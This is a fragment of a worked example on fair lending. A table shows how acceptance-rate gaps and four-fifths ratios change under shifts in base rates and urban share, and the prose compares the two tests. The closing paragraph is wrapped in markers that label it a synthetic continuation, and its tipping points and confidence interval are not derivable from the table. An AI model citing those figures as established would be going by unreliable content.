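| Today | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Both base rates fall by 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.3925 | 0.0775 | 0.84 |
| Urban share falls to 50% | 0.483 | 0.374 | 0.109 | 0.77 |
| Base rates move to 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.3925 | 0.1375 | 0.74 |

The lender passes the four-fifths test today but fails it at the worst label shift and when the urban share drops to 50%, although the gap in the second case is below 0.12. A ratio of 0.8 means the gap is a fifth of the higher acceptance rate, so the four-fifths test is stricter than a 0.12 limit on the gap whenever that rate is below 0.60. A certificate for one measure therefore can't replace a certificate for the other.

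The gap and the ratio therefore have different tipping points. If the base rates move in opposite directions, the lender's gap passes 0.12 after a change of 3.5 percentage points, but its ratio falls below 0.8 after a change of only 1.9 points. Because of sampling error, the 95% interval for today's ratio runs from 0.79 to 0.89, so the lender can't quite show that it meets the 0.8 guideline even now.
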